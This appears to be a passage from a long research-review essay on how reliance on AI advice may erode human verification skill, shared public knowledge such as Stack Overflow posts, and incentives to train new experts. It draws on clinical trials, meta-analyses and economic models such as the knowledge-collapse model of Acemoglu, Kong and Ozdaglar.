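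*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes a similar loop for AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. People who have to approve one action after another stop paying attention and so lose the knowledge they would need to step in, which the paper calls "oversight degrades the overseer". It adds that poor oversight could affect how later systems behave, because developers commonly train models on human feedback. Many organisations depend on this kind of checking. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 agent systems already in use, 74 percent of which relied mainly on human evaluation.

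There is evidence for separate parts of the loop, but *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* is a position paper and doesn't measure the whole loop. The year-long radiotherapy study comes fairly close. It found signs of both reduced effort and lost skill, but it didn't measure whether staff caught fewer of the AI's mistakes.

### Doctors given wrong advice

A randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 tested how doctors respond to wrong advice from an AI. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that 44 doctors, all with 20 hours of training in using AI and judging its output, diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. They could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, and about 70 percent did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Half the doctors had the original recommendations. For the other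 half, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

The doctors given the original advice scored 84.9 percent for diagnostic reasoning, and those given the flawed advice scored 73.3 percent. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5 percent of cases with the original advice and 76.1 percent with the flawed advice.

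The trial's published conclusion attributes the gap between the groups to automation bias, but we can't tell from the design how much of the gap that bias explains, because one group had good advice on six cases and the other on only three. A doctor in the second group who spotted and ignored every planted error would still have had less help than the first group. A third group working without AI would have shown whether bad advice was worse than none.

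*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* also cites an older mammography experiment, from 2023, in which radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80 percent to between 20 and 45 percent when they saw a wrong answer they believed came from an AI. This drop is harder to explain by missing help. Experience reduced the effect but didn't remove it.

Checking the AI's sources may not protect doctors. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians answered questions alone, then saw an AI's answer with citations and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. They corrected 110 wrong answers but abandoned 23 right ones.

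When a physician was right and the AI was wrong, the physician kept the right answer about 65 percent of the time, so these physicians weren't following the AI blindly. Their reading of the citations seemed to matter a great deal. Physicians who thought none of the citations supported the AI's wrong answer kept their own in 23 of 25 cases. Those who thought at least one did kept theirs in only 8 of 23. The numbers are small, and physicians who already found the AI's answer convincing may have been readier to see support for it. Still, the physicians who saw support had looked at the evidence, and in most cases they gave up their right answer.

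The harm from automation bias also depends on how often the AI is wrong. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports an experiment in which pathology experts made 560 assessments with AI support. Wrong advice led them to drop a correct judgment 38 times, and right advice led them to fix a mistake 29 times. A crossover randomised trial in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) tested a much more accurate system, which displayed a wrong prediction in only 120 of 5,264 observations. Adopting the wrong prediction caused harm in 12 of those, a tenth of the AI's errors but only 0.2 percent of all observations. A hospital could reasonably accept that rate, but a doctor using such a system for years would have few chances to learn what its mistakes look like.

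People may also become less sure that they could verify an answer. Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, surveyed students and staff at a German technical university three times over six months, with 21, 36 and 23 participants. The share who used AI daily rose from 52.4 to 95.7 percent. The researchers report that participants' confidence in verifying answers to difficult problems fell to 68.1 percent in the third survey. On the hardest of four maths problems, 47.8 percent of participants answered correctly, and belief that the answer was right exceeded accuracy by 34.6 percentage points.

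This is weak evidence of a trend. The participants were volunteers from a single campus, and the sample changed between surveys, with the share of students rising from 43 to 61 percent. In a group of 23, one changed answer moves the result by more than four percentage points. The study had no comparison group and did not test whether participants could verify an answer. Larger studies could usefully test whether people can tell when they can no longer check an answer.

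### When people make the AI's answers worse

The experiments with planted errors assume that a careful person could have corrected the machine. With a superhuman system, a person's corrections may do more harm than good. In the cost example, suppose the checker also overturns one in every 100 correct answers, and each of these mistakes costs 1,000. Her false corrections cost about 10 per check, more than the 6 she saves by catching errors, so she should leave the answers alone even if checking is free.

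Research on human-AI teams suggests that people do become complacent. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers on generative AI. People working with AI did better than people working alone by 0.53 standard deviations. But in the 171 comparisons where researchers had also tested the AI alone, the team did worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.35 standard deviations.

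The same three researchers had found a similar pattern in 2024, mostly with older kinds of AI. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* reports that in that earlier analysis, the team beat both the person and the AI by 0.46 standard deviations when the person was better than the AI, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) gives an example in which the AI alone was right 73 percent of the time, the person alone 55 percent, and the two together 69 percent.

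Results vary widely between studies. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the 2024 analysis found no overall gain or loss in its most recent studies, from 2022 and 2023. In the 2026 analysis, AI agents searched the literature and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked a sample of only 30 papers at each stage. Trials with doctors are consistent with the main finding. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises two, from 2025 and 2026, in which doctors with AI did better than doctors without it but not clearly better than the AI alone.

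People can sometimes improve on a machine's answers even when they are much weaker than the machine. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), people answered quiz questions with AI teammates. Alone, the people got slightly more than a third right, and the best AI on each team got about three quarters. Together they got 81.7 percent. Only 7.7 percent of the final answers differed from what both AIs had proposed, so the people presumably contributed mostly by choosing well between the AIs' answers.

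A weak checker can help if she makes different mistakes from the AI and an error is easy to recognise once someone points it out. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) works through a case in laboratory safety. If a person notices 80 percent of hazards, an AI notices 60 percent, and their misses are unrelated, only 8 percent of hazards escape both (0.2 × 0.4). Combining their findings works for hazards because anyone can look at an unlabelled bottle and agree that it needs a label. In a hard diagnosis, the doctor and the AI may each propose a different disease, and somebody still has to decide who is right.

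The person's misses also have to be unrelated to the AI's. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) explains that a person and an AI that fail on the same items can't catch each other's errors. Doctors who learned from the AI are more likely to share its blind spots, as is a second AI with similar training.

It can therefore be rational to stop overruling a superhuman system case by case. Checking may still be worthwhile in some kinds of cases, such as when the doctor has examined the patient and the AI has only read the file. In the 2026 meta-analysis, teams did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task, though Vaccaro and colleagues say this needs further experiments. Choosing which cases to review may also matter. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability,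 people had to review 39.2 percent of one system's cases and 29.6 percent of the other's.

Checking can also show how often the AI is wrong, even if no one changes its answers. Doctors could diagnose a random sample of patients before seeing the AI's diagnoses. The AI's diagnoses would stand, and the hospital could investigate the disagreements later. This would also give the doctors practice and the hospital some warning if a new version of the AI were worse.

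The warning would be much weaker if the doctors had lost skill. In the cost example, an AI that makes one error in 200 cases makes about five in a sample of 1,000. A doctor who catches 60 percent of errors finds about three of them, or about six if the error rate doubles. If the AI had not changed, she would still find six or more about one time in 12, so six is a reasonable signal that something is wrong. A doctor who catches 30 percent finds about three errors after the rate doubles, but she would find at least three about one time in five even if nothing had changed. Her hospital would need a larger sample to be equally sure.

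A hospital can rely less on its checkers' judgment by tracking what happens to its patients. But in much of research and government, it may take years to learn whether an answer was right.

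## Shared knowledge: how good private answers could drain it

A doctor who works out a hard case mostly helps her patient. She may also notice that a drug does little for a certain kind of patient, tell her colleagues or publish the case, and so add slightly to what every doctor can know. Nobody pays her for that addition, which is a by-product of solving the case herself. If an AI solves it for her, she no longer produces that knowledge.

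*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) presents a mathematical model of a society that gradually loses this by-product. In the model, AI advice can improve people's decisions today but leave later generations with almost no shared knowledge, an outcome the paper calls knowledge collapse.

The model separates general knowledge, the shared understanding that anyone in a community can use, from knowledge of one person's situation. An investor needs to know both how shares and bonds behave and how much risk she can bear. A doctor has to understand the disease as well as the patient's condition. The model assumes that facts about the case are useless without general knowledge, since a doctor who has recorded every symptom can't treat a disease that nobody understands.

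In each period, a new generation faces new problems, and each person decides how hard to work on hers. By working, she learns more about her case and adds a little to general knowledge. She ignores this addition when deciding how much to work, because it is tiny and only later generations can use it. Once an AI gives her good information about her case, she sensibly works less, and the next generation inherits less general knowledge.

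### How the stock grows and shrinks

The stock of general knowledge changes from one period to the next according to this equation:

1/X(t+1) = 1/(X(t) + new knowledge) + drift

The stock of shared knowledge in period t, X(t), measures how precisely the community knows something everyone needs to know, such as how well a standard treatment works. It is one divided by the variance of the community's best estimate, so a larger X(t) means smaller errors.

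New knowledge is what the current generation adds. It equals each person's effort, times the number of people who pool what they learn, times how much the public learns from each unit of effort. Drift is how much the world changes between periods, as new diseases, drugs and financial products make old knowledge less accurate.

The community's uncertainty is 1/X. People's work reduces it, and changes in the world, the drift, then increase it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the stock X is 4 and the drift is 0.1. If people add 2.67, the stock rises to 6.67 and uncertainty falls from 0.25 to 0.15. The drift then raises uncertainty back to 0.25, so the work has only kept knowledge up to date, and the next generation also starts with a stock of 4.

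Now suppose AI halves the new knowledge to 1.33. The stock rises only to 5.33, so uncertainty is 0.1875. The drift raises uncertainty to 0.2875, and the next generation starts with a stock of 3.48. The table shows what happens if the lower contribution continues. Its last column uses the model's rule that an estimate counts as right if it is within one unit of the truth.

| New knowledge per period | Stock after one period | Stock in the long run | Chance that the general estimate is right in the long run |
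|---|---|---|---|
| 2.67 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 95% |
| 1.33 (half) | 3.48 | 3.05 | 92% |
| 0.53 (a fifth) | 3.12 | 2.06 | 85% |
| 0 | 2.86 | 0 | 0% |

If people permanently halve their contributions, this society loses about a quarter of its stock of shared knowledge, but its general estimates are still right 92 percent of the time. A one-off drop in effort therefore doesn't cause a collapse unless the shrinking stock leads people to work even less.

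### When the loss feeds on itself

General knowledge makes a person's own work more useful. A doctor, for example, has little reason to study a scan closely if nobody knows what the shadows mean. So when the stock of general knowledge falls, people work less, which makes the stock fall further.

Whether this spiral stops depends on the elasticity of effort, which is the percentage by which effort changes when the reward for it changes by 1 percent. If the reward drops by 10 percent, people with an elasticity of 1 work 10 percent less, and people with an elasticity of 4 work about 34 percent less. In the model, effort e lowers a person's payoff by e^α/α, where α is a number above 1. The elasticity is then 1/(α−1), so it is 1 when α = 2 and 4 when α = 1.25. When α is high, this loss rises steeply with effort, so people's effort changes little when the reward changes.

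The dividing line is an elasticity of 4. When a stock that is already very small halves, the amount of new knowledge needed to maintain it falls to about a quarter, because a vague picture of the world loses little when the world changes. The reward for effort falls by about 29 percent. With an elasticity of 4, effort also falls to a quarter, in proportion to what maintenance requires. With an elasticity of 2, effort only halves, so a small enough stock will grow again. With an elasticity of 6, effort falls to an eighth, and the stock drains away.

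When the elasticity is below 4, society's stock of knowledge always settles at a single stable level, as long as it starts above zero. More accurate AI lowers that level, which gradually approaches zero as accuracy increases without limit.

Above 4, the stock of general knowledge has two stable levels, one high and one at zero, with a tipping point between them. More accurate AI lowers the high level and raises the tipping point, so a smaller setback can push society below it. Past a certain accuracy, the high level disappears, and general knowledge drains away no matter how much people started with. A slight improvement in AI can therefore mean that the stock eventually falls to zero instead of only shrinking somewhat.

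A stock of zero means that shared knowledge has become too outdated to help anyone decide, not that the libraries are empty.

### Why better AI can make people worse off

People in the model know how accurate the AI is and reduce their effort by the amount that is best for them. Better advice therefore always helps the person who receives it, and the harm falls on later generations.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a decision succeeds only if the person is right about both the general question and her own case. Without AI, people are right about the general question 95 percent of the time and about their own case 70 percent of the time, so about 67 percent of decisions succeed. A fairly good AI raises accuracy on their own case to 95 percent, while accuracy on the general question falls to 90 percent, so about 86 percent of decisions succeed. An excellent AI raises accuracy on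 their own case to 99 percent, but people do so little work of their own that accuracy on the general question falls to 80 percent, and about 79 percent of decisions succeed.

The excellent AI had little left to improve, and the loss of general knowledge affected every decision. Saved effort also counts as a benefit in the model, so welfare starts to fall somewhat later than the success rate. The MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a plain-language summary from the researchers' own centre, calls the best level of accuracy a "sweet spot".

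Better pooling of knowledge has no such drawback. The model divides people into islands that share what they learn only among themselves. On a larger island, each person's work informs more people, so the stock of knowledge is larger, which makes everyone's work more worthwhile. Larger islands always raise welfare and lower the tipping point. In practice, better pooling could mean better public forums, professional networks and open archives.

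But better pooling can't keep up with improvements in AI for long. For large islands, the AI accuracy that a society can tolerate rises only with the logarithm of the island's size. Going from 10,000 people to 100,000 adds about as much tolerance as going from 100,000 to a million.

It may also matter whether one AI or many do the pooling. A companion paper, *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), models an AI that trains on people's beliefs and feeds a summary back to them. If the AI updates too quickly, no choice of training weights reliably improves what people learn across a wide range of situations, presumably because it keeps learning from people who are repeating what it told them. Specialised AIs trained on local or topic-specific data do improve what people learn, and replacing them with one global AI makes people worse informed about at least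 one thing.

### The proposal to limit accuracy

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar propose that a regulator could make AI advice less accurate by adding random noise to it. Their best policy starts with a temporary moratorium on personalised AI advice, which forces people to work things out for themselves until the stock of knowledge is safely above the tipping point. A permanent cap then holds accuracy at the level that maximises welfare. The regulator can skip the moratorium if the stock is still high, and the cap if AI accuracy hasn't yet passed that level.

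The proof that this policy is best uses average welfare over an infinite future, which no temporary period can change. The result would therefore be the same however many patients died for lack of good advice during a ten-year moratorium, and however many extra breast cancers radiologists missed, as the Swedish screening trial suggests they would.

The cap would also leave little room for error. According to the paper's formulas, when the elasticity is above 4 and very many people pool their knowledge, the best accuracy is between 80 and 100 percent of the accuracy at which collapse becomes certain. A regulator who overestimated the best level by a quarter would cause the collapse that the cap was meant to prevent.

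In *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, Kallel and El Louadi (2026) argue that the proposal is politically unworkable. A company that made its product worse would lose customers to its rivals. Countries would also have to agree on limits that are hard to verify and hard to define, since accuracy has many dimensions. They see more hope in warnings like those on medicines, or in rules for particular professions, some of which already restrict how people may give advice. They would prefer to improve how human knowledge is pooled, which the model also supports and which doesn't require anyone to give worse advice.

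### How much depends on the assumptions

The collapse result depends on how elastic effort is, which nobody has measured. Kallel and El Louadi expect the elasticity to be low among doctors, lawyers and engineers, who have licences and reputations to protect and can be held legally liable, and higher where nobody monitors effort. Acemoglu and colleagues similarly say that mandatory training makes effort less elastic.

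An elasticity of 4 would be high for ordinary work, where most estimates of how much people change their hours when their pay changes are below 1. But those estimates may be a poor guide here, because people can stop puzzling over a problem much more easily than they can cut their working hours.

The dividing line of 4 also depends on how much the contribution to general knowledge falls when private effort falls. In the base model, halving effort halves the contribution. In one of the paper's extensions, the contribution can fall more slowly, and if halving effort reduces it by only 29 percent, the dividing line rises to 8. If the contribution doesn't depend on private effort at all, AI advice can't erode general knowledge by reducing that effort.

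Another simplification is that all members of a generation are alike and so cut their effort by the same amount. In reality, some people will keep investigating things out of curiosity or because it is their job. If a third of the contributors in the worked example never cut back and everyone else stopped completely, new knowledge would be 0.89 per period and the stock would settle at about 2.57. That is a serious loss from 4, but general estimates would still be right 89 percent of the time. A fairly small group of committed people can prevent a total collapse, as long as others can use what they find.

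The base model also assumes that AI itself adds nothing to general knowledge. Kallel and El Louadi consider this the model's most vulnerable assumption. They point to AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, whose predictions any biologist can use. AI could also help people share more of what they learn, for example by turning a doctor's notes on an unusual case into a publishable report.

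Acemoglu and colleagues relax this assumption in an extension on synthetic data, which AI generates without human work. They add a fixed amount of AI-made knowledge to people's contribution in each period, so the stock can't fall to zero. In the worked example, an AI that added 1 per period would hold the stock at 2.70 even if people contributed nothing, and an AI that added 2.67 would replace them entirely.

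The paper argues that its main conclusion holds as long as synthetic data can't fully replace human work, because more accurate advice still lowers the stock of shared knowledge if AI's contribution to it is held fixed. But this extension treats the accuracy of AI's advice and the size of its contribution as separate quantities. The same technical progress is likely to increase both, so the stock could rise as AI improves. According to the paper, synthetic data should work best where a computer can check the results, as in games and formal proofs, and AI does now produce new mathematics. Where checking is slow or costly, as in much of medicine, AI's output is more likely to repeat what it has already learned.

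In another extension, more accurate AI also improves the pooling of human knowledge. The stock of shared knowledge still shrinks towards zero as accuracy grows, unless pooling improves exponentially and faster than a critical rate.

For superhuman AI, the most doubtful assumption may be that advice about a person's own case is useless without general knowledge. This makes sense if the AI supplies facts and the person decides what to do with them. But a patient who takes the right pill can recover without understanding the disease. If an AI also supplies the general knowledge, people could keep making good decisions while their own understanding declined, as long as the AI's knowledge stayed up to date.

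### If the AI gets worse too

In the base model, the accuracy of AI advice is fixed and doesn't fall when general knowledge does. In the version Kallel and El Louadi sketch, AI draws on the same stock of knowledge as people, so its advice gets worse as that stock shrinks. They treat this as the theory's most distinctive prediction. The addition is reasonable, but the original equations don't include it, so AI advice staying good wouldn't refute the original model.

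A decline in AI quality might even prevent a collapse, because it would give people a reason to find things out for themselves again. Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, develops this idea from a result about imitation that the anthropologist Alan Rogers published in 1988. Learning something first-hand takes effort but gives a current answer, while copying someone else takes no effort but may give an outdated one. Copying spreads while most people are still learning, because there are plenty of current answers to copy. As more people copy, more of the answers are out of date, until copying is no better than learning. At that point some people still learn, but the population is no better off than if nobody had ever copied.

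Le applies this to people who can ask an AI instead of finding out for themselves, when the AI trains partly on text that earlier AIs wrote. In one experiment, Le trained a series of simple language models, each on the output of the one before. After twelve generations, about four fifths of the rare words had disappeared from the training text. When 30 percent of each generation's text was fresh human writing, only about a quarter disappeared. Le also calculates what share of people must keep supplying fresh text.

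The two theories differ on how a loss of knowledge affects the motive to learn. In the model by Acemoglu and colleagues, people who know less get less out of their own work, so they do less of it. In Le's model, the loss makes the AI less reliable, so finding things out for oneself becomes worthwhile again, and knowledge settles at a mediocre level instead of vanishing.

Le's version requires people to notice that the AI has become worse. A programmer whose AI suggests an outdated command usually finds out within minutes, when the program fails. A patient who gets an outdated treatment may never find out. The correction should therefore work better in programming than in medicine.

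Baumann and Akçay (2026), in *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse*, model an AI that deteriorates as it trains on its own output. In their model, each person has good reason to use the AI, but widespread use can lower its quality and leave everyone worse off.

### Stack Overflow

Stack Overflow, a public website where programmers answer each other's questions, is a good place to test the theory. A programmer who solves a rare problem gets a working program, but the explanation she posts mostly helps strangers.

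del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024), in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, compared the site's weekly posts with those on four similar sites from January 2022 to May 2023. ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Two of the comparison sites were for programmers in Russia and China, where ChatGPT was officially unavailable, and two were for mathematics, which ChatGPT was then bad at. Compared with these sites, Stack Overflow lost 15 percent of its posts on average over the first six months, and about 25 percent by the end of them. The comparison sites probably lost some posts to ChatGPT too, in which case the true effect was larger.

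In the six months after ChatGPT's release, the number of weekly posts on Stack Overflow fell from around 60,000 to 40,000. It had been falling since 2016, but only by about 7,000 a year.

The missing posts included more than duplicates and beginners' questions. If only those had disappeared, votes on the remaining posts should have improved, but they barely changed. Experienced users also cut back about as much as new ones.

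The decline has since gone much further. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, analysed 2.27 million questions about 30 programming languages. By November 2025, three years after ChatGPT's release, people were asking about 80 percent fewer questions than the earlier trend predicted. As in the earlier study, the fall was generally steeper for languages that already had many questions on the site, which are probably the ones AI knows best.

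Han and colleagues also had an AI grade the difficulty of 54,600 questions about the programming language Python. Basic questions fell from 33 to 7 percent of the total, while advanced ones rose from 15 to 54 percent. They conclude that complex knowledge "persists", but these are shares of a much smaller total. If Python questions also fell by 80 percent, then where there were once 100 questions, 15 of them advanced, there are now 20, about 11 of them advanced. So programmers are probably asking fewer advanced questions in public too, although the drop is far smaller than for basic ones.

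In the worked example, an 80 percent fall in new knowledge would eventually halve the stock. The real loss of knowledge is probably smaller than the loss of posts, because one more question about a basic Python loop adds almost nothing new. But beginners did learn from asking easy questions and trying to answer them.

These figures are what the model would predict, but we can't calculate the elasticity from them because nobody knows how much less rewarding AI made posting. An 80 percent fall implies an elasticity of about 4 if posting became a third less rewarding, but 1 if it became 80 percent less rewarding.

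### Reddit and Wikipedia

Not every website has declined as Stack Overflow did. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) compared 26 Reddit communities that give practical advice, such as on law, money and health, with 90 hobby communities, such as those for knitting, over the same six calendar months before and after ChatGPT's release. Posts in the advice communities rose by 5.1 percent relative to the hobby communities, and the study rules out a relative fall of more than 3.4 percent.

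They also tested whether AI-written posts could be hiding a drop in human ones. By their best estimate, the share of AI-written posts rose 2 to 3 percentage points more in the advice communities than in the hobby ones. That difference would have had to be 5.1 points to hide even the smallest fall that an earlier study reported for Reddit.

Ibrahim and Zaki think some earlier studies mistook old trends for effects of AI. They repeated their analysis at 66 dates before ChatGPT's release and found that different kinds of community were already diverging by about as much as the published effects. Reddit communities for idle curiosity, for example, lost 18 percent of their posts in the year around ChatGPT's release, but they had been losing about 18 percent a year for at least five years.

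This is a fair warning about the 25 percent figure for Stack Overflow, because anything that hurt only that site would look like an effect of ChatGPT. It explains the later decline less convincingly. Drift of 18 percent a year compounds to 45 percent over three years, but Stack Overflow fell 80 percent below a trend that was already declining.

The Reddit results show that people haven't generally stopped asking each other for help. Ibrahim and Zaki report that *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities* (Burtch, Lee and Chen, 2024) found no decline even in Reddit's communities for programmers. One explanation is that people go to Reddit partly for company and shared experience, while Stack Overflow offers little besides answers. However, the main Reddit comparison ends in May 2023, when AI was much weaker. In a later comparison, covering 2024 and 2025, posts in the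 advice communities were up by 24 percent. By then Google had changed how it showed Reddit's content in search results, so the effect of AI is hard to isolate.

The evidence from Wikipedia is mixed. In *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT* (2025), Liang Lyu and colleagues compared articles that resembled ChatGPT's output with articles that didn't. Among popular, recently created articles, views and edits fell more for the similar ones after ChatGPT's release. But in 2024, Neal Reeves and colleagues compared twelve language editions and found no overall fall in views, visitors, edits or editors, though views and visitors grew more slowly in languages where ChatGPT was available. By then, AI seems to have replaced some visits to Wikipedia without reducing the total work people put into it.

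### Discussion that moved out of sight

Public posts may also be falling because people are having the same discussions elsewhere. Kallel and El Louadi suggest that these may have moved to private chats, companies' internal wikis and AI training data. A programmer who used to post a question on Stack Overflow might now ask a colleague, or work through it at length with a chatbot and learn just as much.

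*Coding Alone?* (Jiang, 2026) offers some evidence that people's work has become less connected to public discussion. The study followed about 38,000 freelance programmers on GitHub, a code-sharing website, from 2019 to 2025. Programmers used to comment on and review other people's work more in the quarters when they produced more themselves. After mid-2022, this link weakened by about 44 percent. Among 237 programmers who also answered a survey, it weakened when each said they had started using AI, and more so for heavier users. The link to output weakened more for asking for information and fixing errors than for making contact with new people, which makes sense if a chatbot can help with a bug but can't introduce anyone to a collaborator.

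A weaker link doesn't prove that people contribute less, though, because it could also appear if AI helped them write much more code while they commented as often as before. Jiang's data don't cover private projects, email or chat services such as Slack and Discord, so they can't show how much discussion has moved there.

In the model, shared knowledge would shrink even if all public discussion moved to private channels. A programmer who explains a solution to 50 colleagues still adds to general knowledge, but only within their company. Other companies have to solve the same problem again, and each ends up with less knowledge than if they had shared what they learned.

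Conversations with chatbots could have the opposite effect. An AI company can learn from millions of users and pass on what it learns to all of them, which would pool knowledge among more people than Stack Overflow ever did. But as del Rio-Chanona and colleagues point out, those conversations belong to the company, and neither the public nor its competitors can use them.

Kallel and El Louadi propose studying teams and companies that adopted AI at different times to find out whether people have moved their discussions or stopped working things out. Researchers would count public contributions before and after adoption, and would need agreements with companies to see private ones. They would also have to separate people who contribute less from people who stop altogether, because Kallel and El Louadi expect a collapse to come mainly from people stopping. The study would measure only the first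 few years, but the model's outcome depends on how habits and professional training change over generations.

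## Investment in people: whether students, employers and funders would stop training experts

Stack Overflow lost the contributions of people who already knew how to program. A society can also lose expertise if too few young people start training to replace the experts who retire, even if no one forgets a skill or stops sharing what they know.

Students, employers and funders have to decide whether to invest in training years before they know how good AI will be. An American who wants to become a radiologist spends four years in medical school and then five or six in residency, which is paid hospital training. A student who starts in 2026 has to guess what AI will be able to do in 2036, and so do the hospitals and government programmes that pay for residencies. If they all guess that AI will be reading the scans by then, the country will have no new radiologists in 2036, even if they guessed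 wrong.

### The decision to train

Suppose, with invented numbers, that training costs a student $1 million in fees and lost earnings. It brings her $3 million in extra income if people still need her skill when she finishes, and nothing if AI has replaced her. On average, she gains money from training only if the chance that people will still need her skill is above one third.

A student who thinks AI has a 60 percent chance of taking over should still train, because her expected return is $1.2 million. At 75 percent, it falls to $750,000, and she should do something else. Forecasts about AI differ by much more than 15 percentage points. Students also read the same news, so many could change their minds at once.

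An expert also benefits people who never pay her. If the AI fails, or its supplier triples the price, a country with a reserve of experts can cope better than one without. Suppose this reserve value averages $400,000 per expert across all possible outcomes. Training her is then worthwhile for society if her chance of being needed is above 20 percent. At 25 percent, training her would cost $1 million and be worth $1.15 million to society, but the student would get only $750,000 of that and so wouldn't train. A grant of slightly more than $250,000 would make training worthwhile for her.

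This argument supports keeping some experts but not keeping a profession at its present size, because the first thousand people who can check an AI's diagnoses are worth far more as a reserve than the fiftieth thousand.

Scarcity should also correct some of the loss. If many students stay away and AI then falls short of expectations, those who did train can charge more. If their return doubles to $6 million, training pays off as long as the chance of AI falling short is above one in six. But a new radiologist takes about ten years to train, so higher pay would increase supply slowly. It also rewards experts only for work that somebody buys, so it wouldn't maintain a reserve of experts that nobody is using.

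Employers train juniors partly to get routine work done. A law firm, for example, needs someone to check documents, and its juniors accept long hours because they are learning. If AI does that work more cheaply, juniors have much less to offer in return for training.

### Ide's model of apprenticeship

Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, presents an economic model of this exchange. People work first as novices and then as experts. Each expert needs novices or machines to do routine tasks, and the novices learn from her what nobody can fully write down, such as when to distrust a standard method. In the model, a novice becomes exactly as skilled as the expert she worked for.

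The main result is that automating entry-level work raises output immediately but permanently lowers growth. Growth falls even if every novice still finds a job, because some of them now learn from worse experts.

In Ide's illustrative example, every ten working experts need 17 novices. There are only as many novices as experts, so the best 59 percent of experts hire all the novices and the rest produce nothing. The next generation therefore learns only from the better experts. If machines take over some of the novices' tasks, and ten experts need only 12 novices, the best experts hire fewer people. The novices they turn away go to weaker experts who couldn't attract staff before. The share of experts who pass on their skills rises to 83 percent, which lowers the average quality of what novices learn.

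Output grows in each period, or career stage, by a factor of n^θ, where n is the number of novices per working expert and θ measures how far the best experts stand above the rest. With θ at 0.5, growth falls from about 30 percent per period to about 10 percent. Output is at first 68 percent higher than it would have been without the new machines, because the machines do the tasks better and more experts can work. The advantage shrinks to 41 percent one period later, then to 19 percent, and is gone by the third period. After that, the society with more automation falls further behind.

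The experts automate too much because novices can't pay them the full value of their teaching. A novice would gain a great deal from working for an expert, but she can't borrow against her future skill, and the most she can offer is to work for free. The expert therefore replaces novices with machines even when the loss to later generations exceeds the gain from automating.

In the first version of the paper, Ide estimated that automating 5 percent of entry-level tasks would reduce annual US growth by about 0.05 percentage points, and automating 30 percent would reduce it by about 0.35 points. With 30 percent automated, output would be 7 to 12 percent higher within a decade but 16 to 20 percent lower after a century. Ide calls these back-of-the-envelope calculations, and they leave out any new junior jobs or faster innovation that AI might bring.

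Some evidence suggests that mentors and first jobs matter this much. Ide cites a 2006 study by Paul Oyer, which found that economists who finished their doctorates in a weak job market started at lower-ranked institutions and published less for years afterwards. A more recent study by Natalia Emanuel and colleagues found that young software engineers who sat near experienced coworkers received more feedback and later wrote better code.

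The result reverses if AI saves experts so much supervision time that they take on more projects and hire more novices overall, or if it creates enough new work for novices. Automating tasks that teach nothing does no harm. Ide thinks the early evidence on generative AI fits displacement of novices better than expanded hiring.

The assumption most likely to fail with superhuman AI is that novices must learn from human experts. The first version of the paper included AI assistants that give novices expert advice, which made up for some of the lost mentoring but also gave novices less reason to seek hands-on experience. An AI that taught better than any human expert could make up for more of the lost mentoring, if novices still wanted to learn.

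### Enrolment, hiring and doctoral places

Fewer American students are choosing computing. According to the National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026), enrolment in computer and information science fell in autumn 2026 by 12.4 percent at four-year colleges, 12.3 percent at two-year colleges and 10.4 percent among graduate students. Total undergraduate enrolment rose by 0.6 percent.

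The EDU Ledger's *Fall College Enrollment Holds Steady as Master’s Programs Slide, Clearinghouse Finds* (2026) attributes this year's changes to affordability, new limits on federal graduate loans, and uncertainty about AI in technology fields. Affordability affects every subject, so it can't explain why undergraduates left computing. Apart from AI, a better explanation is that computing had grown unusually fast. MarketWatch's *Colleges raced to build massive computer-science departments* (2026) describes a boom turning to bust, and some of the decline may be a return to normal.

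Enrolment in health subjects rose by 6.2 percent at four-year colleges, even though AI now does very well in tests of diagnosis. Students seem to be responding more to available jobs than to what AI can do. That is reassuring about medicine for now, but it also means a few years of weak hiring could drive students away from a field that will need them later.

The evidence on junior hiring is mixed. Ide cites a 2025 study by Seyed Hosseini and Guy Lichtinger, who found that firms adopting generative AI cut junior employment by 9 percent relative to other firms, with no effect on senior staff. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a 16 percent relative decline in early-career employment in the occupations most exposed to AI. Both studies tried to account for other changes in the economy, but firms that adopt AI early may differ from the rest in ways that are hard to measure.

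By contrast, Andrew Johnston and Christos Makridis found that young workers gained jobs and pay as AI spread, though Brynjolfsson and colleagues think their data may be too coarse. In Brazil, AI seems to have displaced young administrative workers but helped those in production. A Danish study found that workers widely adopted chatbots, with little measurable effect on earnings. None of this evidence tests Ide's main mechanism, because the hiring studies don't track whom juniors learned from after missing out on jobs.

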